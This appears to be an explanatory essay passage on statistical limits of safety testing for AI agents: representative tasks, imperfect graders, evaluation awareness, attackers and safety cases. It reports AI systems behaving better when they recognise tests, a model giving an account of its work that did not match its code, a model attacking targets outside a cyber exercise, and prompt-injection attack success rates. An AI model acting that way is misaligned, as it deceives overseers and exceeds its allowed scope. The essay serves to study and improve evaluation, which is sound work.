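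If none of the 3,000 runs failed, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1% for the test's mix of tasks but 0.5% for the customer whose tasks are half hard. In the worst case, the agent fails only on hard tasks, and the 300 clean runs on those show only that it fails on fewer than 1% of them. In general, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio between a task type's share of use and its share of the test. Here hard tasks make up 50% of use and 10% of the test, so the bound is five times higher.

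Reweighting can't help with task types that the test left out, because they have no measured failure rate to reweight. If such types make up 2% of the customer's tasks, the agent might fail on all of them, so the overall bound rises to about 2.1%. The company can check how common these tasks are in a usage log. If it draws 3,000 tasks at random and the test covered the type of every one, untested types make up less than 0.1% of use, with 95% confidence. Adding this to the original bound of 0.1% gives an overall bound of 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence. But the log can't include new types of task that customers will bring next year.

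In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use much finer groups for machine-learning classifiers. They estimate how often inputs in each small region, including slightly altered ones, produce a wrong answer, and combine this estimate with the region's share of actual use. One test input then provides evidence about its neighbours. It is harder to say which tasks are neighbours for an agent, since a change of format alone can alter the result, as section one showed.

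They also distinguish tests that search for as many failures as possible from tests that estimate how often failures happen. Many published safety scores come from the first kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, includes tests built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use.

Testing on real tasks avoids much of this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which developers have the new model continue past conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and a monitoring model flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73 flags. Astra's flag rate is 0.063%, with a 95% upper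 bound of 0.084%.

OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers have different tasks. The method keeps the earlier part of each conversation fixed, so it can't show where the new model's own earlier actions would have led. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators can rarely repeat the test, because developers usually cannot share private conversations.

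### Failures the grader misses

The 34 flags don't include any serious misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Suppose the company's grader catches only half of all failures. It then marks a run as a failure with probability p/2, so 3,000 runs with no failures marked show only that p/2 is below 0.1%, and the bound on p doubles to 0.2%. If the grader catches one in ten, the bound is 1%.

The company can't tell from the test record how many failures the grader catches, because a broken grader that passes everything would produce the same 3,000 successes. It needs to test the grader on runs it knows are failures, perhaps from an earlier version or made by deliberately spoiling successful runs. If the grader catches all of 20 such failures, it catches at least 86% of failures like these, with 95% confidence, and the bound on p rises only to 0.12%. If it catches 10 of the 20, the true share could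 be as low as 30%, and the bound rises to 0.33%. Combining the two bounds lowers the guaranteed confidence to 90%. Real failures may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

Graders also raise false alarms. If a grader catches a share s of failures and wrongly marks a share f of successes as failures, the share of all runs that it marks is

r = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (r − f)/(s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

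The correction works poorly for rare failures. Suppose p is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly marks 1% of successes as failures. In 3,000 runs, it will mark about 33 as failures, of which only about three really are. If by chance it marks 25, the corrected estimate is −0.19%. The company would also have to measure the false alarm rate precisely. An estimate from 1,000 known successes would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, three times the failure probability itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak. If a grader catches 30% of failures and wrongly marks 20% of successes as failures, the formula multiplies any error in r by ten.

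A reviewer can remove the false alarms by checking the 33 marked runs. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the other 2,967. If the reviewer checks 300 of those at random and finds no failures, up to 1% of the 2,967 could still be failures.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a statistical model that measures a grader's biases while it evaluates the AI system. They work at the UK AI Security Institute. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the work, explains that AI graders tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family. The method is a Bayesian regression that predicts each grade from features of the grader and the answer. For pass-or-fail grades, a simple version could be

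log-odds of a failure mark = β₀ + β₁ × (AI grader) + β₂ × (length) + β₃ × (AI grader × length),

where "AI grader" is 1 for an AI and 0 for a human, and length is measured from the average. If β₁ is −0.7, the AI's odds of marking an answer of average length as a failure are half the human's. A negative β₃ means that the AI becomes more lenient than the human as answers get longer. The result is a range of plausible values for each coefficient, which is useful when people have graded only a few answers.

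The model measures disagreement between graders, so it can identify the AI's errors only if the human grades are right. If both graders marked every run in a test as a success, the model could show little about how either would grade a real failure.

A system can also mislead the human reviewers who check it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating and at first thought the grader's few failure marks were bugs, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the account did not match the model's code.

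### Agents that recognise the test

Many language models can tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Its main score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three leading companies scored highest in its family.

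That experiment shows what models can do when asked, while system cards report how often they mention being tested without a prompt to do so. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such mentions in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. These figures are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, which makes such counts less dependable.

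Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

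The evidence on how awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. In one setting designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

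Models can also do worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, as Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found for all six models they studied in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for substantially improved their results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. peralice's added line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the two findings may be compatible.

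A model may behave worse in a test because it thinks its actions have no consequences. In simulated cybersecurity exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how much this influenced its actions.

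For a company with a clean test, better behaviour under test is the dangerous case. Suppose the agent recognises a share a of the test runs and never fails in those, and that it fails in the others as often as it does in real use. The failure rate in the test is then (1 − a)p, and 3,000 clean runs give a bound of

0.1%/(1 − a).

The bound is 0.2% if the agent recognises half the runs and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, because a clean record is then equally likely whether the agent fails in real use once in a billion runs or once in 20. Even a million more runs of the same kind would not help.

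In 20,000 of Apollo's test runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra never falsified a data label. This gives an exact upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification in those runs. Yet Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and because Apollo had only three days. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another model so often mentioned being tested that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment.

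Better evidence requires a different kind of test. Replaying real tasks reduces the signs of testing without removing them. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. When a judge model saw a replayed run beside the original, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also try to suppress its recognition of a test. Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently under test, and it then behaved as it did with real users.

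### Users who choose their inputs

An operational profile describes ordinary users, who do not try to make the agent fail. Suppose a certain phrase makes the company's agent delete customer records, and ordinary users type it once in a billion tasks. A test of 3,000 tasks would almost certainly miss it, and the failure probability in ordinary use would be negligible, but an attacker who discovers the phrase could cause a failure on every attempt.

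Adding attackers to the profile does not solve this. If 1 in 10,000 tasks came from an attacker who succeeded half the time, the failure probability would rise by 0.005 percentage points. But attackers repeat what works and share it with others, so the increase could be a hundred times larger next month.

Evaluators therefore often measure the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the behaviours tested, was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

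Extrapolating from 15 attempts to 1,000 is risky. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, an 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. If instead attacks always succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, more attempts would not raise the success rate. Even then, real attackers could learn from their failures and try something new.

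Old attacks can also make a new model look safer than it is. OpenAI's fixed set of attacks came from automated attackers instructed to get past earlier GPT models, which is partly why those models did badly on it. A new model could have different weaknesses. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by taking half the attacks from an attacker it had not used to train Astra.

The basic bound still works if each run is a whole attack campaign. If 20 independent teams each spend a week attacking the agent and all fail, then with 95% confidence, at most 14% of similar teams would succeed in a week. This bound does not cover more skilled teams or longer campaigns. It is also much weaker than a bound of 0.1%, even though each team may have made thousands of attempts.

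### Records without the type of failure

A sound test can still leave out information the analysis needs. Salako and Muhammad showed this with the safety monitor in section nine, but the reason is easier to see with the company's agent.

Suppose one of its 3,000 runs failed. The agent can fail in two ways, by deleting a record it should have kept or keeping one it should have deleted. Before the test, the company was 90% sure that the total failure probability was at most 1 in 10,000. It also believes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 1 in a million. It wants to know how sure it can be, under the least favourable prior, that the total is at most 1 in 1,000.

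| What the log contains | Worst-case confidence |
|---|---|
| No failures | 99.3% |
| One failure, type unknown | 26% |
| One failure, a wrongful deletion | 12% |
| One failure, a wrongful deletion, with no minimum rate for either type | 0% |

If the log does not give the type of failure, the good agent that fits the results worst is one that almost never fails. If the log shows a wrongful deletion, an even worse fit is a good agent that almost never deletes records wrongly but makes the other mistake as often as the 1 in 10,000 limit allows. This agent would be unlikely to produce the wrongful deletion, and its other mistakes make the 2,999 successes less likely too. The evidence therefore shifts further towards a bad agent.

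The company can be misled because 26% already looks very cautious. The worst-case method guarantees the lowest confidence only for the data and model the assessor gives it. Salako and Muhammad prove that the confidence calculated from the incomplete log is never lower than the lowest confidence calculated from the possible complete logs. They propose calculating the confidence for every combination of types that could have occurred and reporting the lowest. After two failures, for example, the assessor would check two of one type, two of the other, and one of each.

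The missing detail makes no difference to the company's test, which had no failures. It would matter after the first failure, when the company might find that nobody had kept enough information to classify it. Classification can be difficult even with good records. If a car's safety monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to reconstruct it by simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume that these reconstructions are right.

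The same problem can arise with operating conditions. They cite an earlier comparison by Popov, in which a worst-case analysis of self-driving cars was sometimes more optimistic than an ordinary Bayesian analysis that separated the cars' modes of operation.

### How doubt limits the claim

If the company knows roughly how large each fault in the test is, it can adjust the bound. Suppose hard tasks are five times as common in use as in the test, the grader catches half of all failures, and the agent recognises half of the test runs and behaves perfectly in those. If these effects are separate, they multiply, and the bound from 3,000 clean runs rises from 0.1% to

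0.1% × 5 × 2 × 2 = 2%.

Often the company only suspects that something is wrong with the test. Suppose the test is valid with probability 0.9, and a valid test would support the claim with 99% confidence. If the test is invalid, the claim might be false, so the overall confidence could be as low as

0.9 × 99% = 89%.

Even an infinitely long test could not raise this guarantee above 90%. To reach 95% with the current test, the company would need to be at least 96% sure that the test is valid.

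Doubt also affects the expected number of failures. Suppose that after seeing the results, the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the test is invalid and the agent really fails in 5% of runs. This adds 1% × 5% = 0.05% to the expected failure probability, however long the test was. The table uses a uniform prior for the case where the test is valid.

| Clean runs | Expected failures in the next million if the test is certainly valid | With a 1% chance that it is invalid |
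|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 333 | 830 |
| 30,000 | 33 | 533 |
| 3 million | 0.3 | 500 |

After 3,000 runs without a failure, a 1% doubt about the test already accounts for most of the expected failures, so a thousand times as much testing would reduce the total by only 40%.

The company's 1% doubt about the test may not stay at 1% during a long test. An invalid test that can't detect failures always produces a clean record, while a valid one does so only if the agent is good, so each success is also slight evidence that the test is invalid. With section three's Beta(1, 9999) prior, the doubt rises from 1% to 1.3% after 3,000 clean runs and to 24% after 300,000. With a uniform prior, under which a valid test would be very unlikely to come out clean, 3,000 clean runs would raise the doubt to 97%. Doubt about independence had a similar effect in section six.

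Checking the test is therefore a better use of money than extending it. If an old version of the agent is known to fail in 5% of real tasks, the company could run that version through the same test. A valid test would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one failure in 100 runs. If the old version passed all 100, the company should stop trusting the test. If it failed about five times, the tasks and the grader would probably be adequate for that version's kinds of mistake. That result would not rule out evaluation awareness, because the new version might be better at recognising tests.

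### Putting the doubts into a safety case

Engineers usually present this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and assessing confidence in them. The method has roughly four stages.

1. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and checks that the smaller claims together imply the main one.
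2. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. "The agent recognises the test" is a defeater for the claim that test behaviour predicts behaviour in use.
3. The developer investigates each defeater, then refutes it with evidence, changes the system or the argument, or records it as a remaining doubt.
4. If the developer wants a number, it assigns a probability to each of the smallest claims and combines them.

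There are two simple ways to combine the probabilities. The "product" method multiplies them, which is correct if the claims are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit on overall confidence even if the doubts are related.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025) applied the method to the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They split this into two claims: that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. They then calculated the confidence for a small part of the argument, which had seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in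 each component. Multiplying the confidences gives 95.2%, and adding the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of 4.9%. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in that part would be only 70% by the product method and 65% by the sum of doubts.

The company's claim about its agent could also have seven parts.

- The test tasks match actual use.
- The grader catches the failures that matter.
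- The agent behaves the same way when tested.
- The runs are independent.
- The version on sale is the one tested.
- Attackers cannot reach the agent.
- Given all this, 3,000 clean runs show that p is below 0.1%.

Suppose the company is 99% sure of each of the first six claims and has the usual 95% confidence in the last. The doubts add up to 11%, which leaves 89% confidence for all seven together. About 4,960 clean runs could raise confidence in the last claim to 99.3%, but no amount of the same kind of testing would do this for the claim about recognising tests.

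Barrett and colleagues suggest that separate arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments each justified 90% confidence, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But the arguments might share a mistaken assumption, just as separately written programs can share a fault. A second argument based on a different benchmark would add little if the agent recognised both benchmarks as tests.

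### Can confidence have a number?

Supporters of numerical confidence argue that it shows developers which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. Barrett and colleagues found reliable numbers hard to produce, but thought the attempt could improve a safety case. To make the estimates reproducible, they had language models play a panel of experts who each give a probability. This makes the process easier to repeat but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The study of priors in section three found that different companies' models made largely the same mistakes, so agreement within such a panel could be misleading.

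Developers often describe the main risks in words. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low", up from "very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

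Describing doubts in words avoids false precision, which is a danger when nobody has data on how often arguments like these turn out to be wrong. A weather forecaster can check a claim of 95% confidence against hundreds of past forecasts, but a developer has only a handful of comparable releases. But an outsider can't tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, or calculate what seven "low" doubts add up to. Numbers are most useful for showing that a claim is too strong. Anyone who accepts a 10% chance that the test is invalid should not accept a 95% guarantee based on it, and the same is true if the actual figure is 8% or 15%.

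A developer can also make a more modest claim, such as that the chance of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage. It is easier to be confident in that claim than in the claim that a system poses no cyber risk. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend including such a probability in the argument itself when the developer wants to show one. The methods in the earlier sections can then supply part of the evidence.

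### Systems that nobody fully understands

People also disagree about whether methods from reliability engineering suit systems whose workings are poorly understood. The arithmetic does not depend on how the system works, so three thousand independent, representative, correctly graded successes support the same bound for a neural network as for a pump. Dong and colleagues designed their method to work with any trained classifier, and Salako and Muhammad apply theirs to monitors in self-driving cars that may use machine learning.

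The difficulty is justifying the assumptions. An engineer who tests a pump knows which conditions affect it and has no reason to think it works better during a test. But even conventional software can detect a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did when it reduced emissions only under test conditions. Investigators could look for that behaviour in the code. Nobody can yet read a large language model's weights that way, so evidence that the model behaves the same in tests and in use has to come mostly from comparing the two.

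Established industries also have standards that set how much work each level of risk requires, such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for the most capable AI models, so each developer decides for itself when it has done enough. Copying an existing standard would not be enough, because those standards do not address systems that recognise tests. A standard for these models could require developers to report how often a model recognises a test and how its behaviour changes when it does.
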